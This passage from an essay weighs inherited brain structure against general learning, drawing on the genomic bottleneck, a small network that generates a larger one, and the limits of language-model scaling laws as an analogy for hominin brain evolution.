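about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to store rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections, and he suggests that the need for short rules favours circuits that are useful in many situations.

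He also argues that training an artificial network corresponds to both evolution and learning within a lifetime. An animal gets part of its ability from evolution and part from its own experience, while a network usually starts with random weights and has to get nearly everything from its data. On this account, comparing the number of examples a network needs with the number a child needs is misleading.

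Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made a similar comparison in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, citing newborn zebras much as Zador cites colts. He described pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, as a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that prepared animal brains. He added that pre-training gives a model both knowledge and general ways of solving problems, and that too much knowledge may be a hindrance. An evolved prior might likewise consist mostly of good ways to learn, with few facts about the world.

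Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the answer may differ between skills. He thinks evolution probably helped people a lot with sight, hearing and movement, because their ancestors needed those abilities for so long. This could explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Language, mathematics and programming are much more recent. He argued that if people also learn those quickly and reliably, they may have a better general learning method than artificial networks do.

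This is a sensible test, but a recent skill can still depend on old priors, as reading does. A programmer must track objects, causes and goals, and brains have dealt with those for a very long time. Language is also much older than mathematics, so hominins may have evolved some priors for it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies brain-like AI, gives general learning an even larger role. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings, and treats this as the main source of human intelligence. He thinks the algorithm is simple enough that researchers could one day write it down. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he says the cortex is not literally uniform, and compares the differences between its areas to differences in a network's layout and hyperparameters, settings such as how fast it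 learns. He thinks the rest of the brain needs its own explanation, and in his model the brainstem and hypothalamus act as the innate steering system described earlier.

The creation of Nicaraguan Sign Language seems to be evidence that children are very capable learners. When deaf children came together in new schools around 1980, they developed a language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one and they could not have copied its grammar from an existing language. But linguists who believe in innate grammar cite the same case, because the children might have drawn the missing rules from their own priors.

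Byrnes's account also leaves open how hard the algorithm was to find. Even a short program can take a very long time to find. If evolution found the cortical algorithm long before hominins appeared, enlarging the cortex could have been easy even if finding the algorithm was hard.

### A small network that builds a large one

Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small genome could encode useful abilities in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used one small network as the genome and a much larger one as the brain:

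1. Every unit in the large network has a label, written as a string of ones and zeros.
2. The small network takes the labels of two units and gives the weight of the connection between them.
3. Repeating this for every pair of connected units produces the whole large network.
4. The researchers test the large network on a task before it has any training of its own.
5. They adjust the small network so that the weights it generates work better from the start.

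In a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, a layer that connects each of the 784 pixels to each of 800 units has 627,200 weights. Ten bits are enough to label any pixel or any unit, so the small network that describes this layer needs only 20 inputs, ten for the pixel and ten for the unit. With 90 units between its inputs and its output, the small network has 1,981 adjustable numbers, less than 1/300 of the number of weights in the layer.

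At a few hundredfold compression, the digit network got more than nine in ten images right before any training, compared with one in ten by guessing. This was close to a fully trained network's accuracy, but accuracy fell as compression rose towards a thousandfold. The team also tried the method on colour photographs and on video games such as Space Invaders. The compressed starting point helped networks learn new sets of images in the harder photograph task, but not in the simple digit task.

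The result answers one objection to the inherited-structure view, that the genome is too small to hold rich priors. A short description can produce a large network that works immediately, provided the network's weights follow regular patterns. The experiment shows that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but not that animals inherit this much or that evolution could find such genomes in a given time. The researchers adjusted the small network using detailed information about every error on many thousands of examples, whereas selection acts only through survival and reproduction.

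The ratio also gives a rough estimate of how much hominins could have added. The 1.25 kilobytes that Worden's limit allows for hominin additions to the brain would hold about 310 4-byte numbers. At 300-fold compression, these would specify about 94,000 weights, or 15 per cent of the digit layer above. The 1.25 megabytes that Worden allows for the whole inherited design would specify about 94 million weights, roughly a millionth of the number of synapses in a human brain. Specifying more would take much greater compression, for example by repeating the same circuit many times, and the remaining weights would have to be learned.

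### What scaling results can support

The scaling view gets its best support by analogy from experiments in which researchers enlarge a network and keep its design the same. In *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes. They found that the average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, was close to

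1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is error that no amount of scaling removes. Tripling N cuts the middle term by 31 per cent, and tripling D cuts the last by 26 per cent.

Steady gains like these can still produce sudden new abilities. If a task has ten steps and a learner gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in language models arise this way, because the tests give no credit for partial success. The large gap between humans and chimpanzees could have a similar cause, as Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest for memory.

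The analogy fails badly if one puts the brain's numbers into the formula. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, and that GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a weight, the term for size is 0.007 and the term for data is 0.65. For a learner with a third of the synapses and a third of the data, the terms are 0.010 and 0.89. Nearly 99 per cent of the human advantage would then come from the longer childhood, and very little from tripling the brain.

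It is hard to believe that hominins gained so little from an organ that uses so much energy. The formula comes from models with at most about 16 billion weights, so this calculation extends it several thousandfold. A synapse also differs from a weight, and children learn from sight, touch and their own actions as well as from words. We therefore cannot infer from the scaling of language models how much a primate gains from more neurons.

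The goals of learning also differ. Language models learn to predict text, most of which people wrote after thousands of years of accumulating knowledge. Early hominins had no written text to learn from, and had to find food, avoid danger and get on with each other while they learned. A network that acquires grammar from text shows that a general learner can pick up grammar from enough examples, but it cannot show how the first speakers came to speak grammatically.

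It is also unclear which part of a brain's history corresponds to training. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, treats learning within a lifetime as much faster than evolution. If a brain updates its connections twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection acts once per generation. That comparison likens a network's training to childhood, whereas on Karpathy's, much of the training does the work that evolution did for brains. If Karpathy is right, a network's long training is a reason to expect that brains need a lot of preparation from somewhere, which fits the inherited-structure view better than the scaling view.

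Experiments also show that architecture affects how much a network gains from scale. Researchers tried many designs before they settled on the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and older designs gained less from the same increase in size. Even the chick-trained networks used learning rules that people had chosen. Because scaling experiments start after someone has found a design worth enlarging, they can support the claim that hominins mainly needed more of the brain they already had, but they cannot show that the primate brain was easy to evolve.
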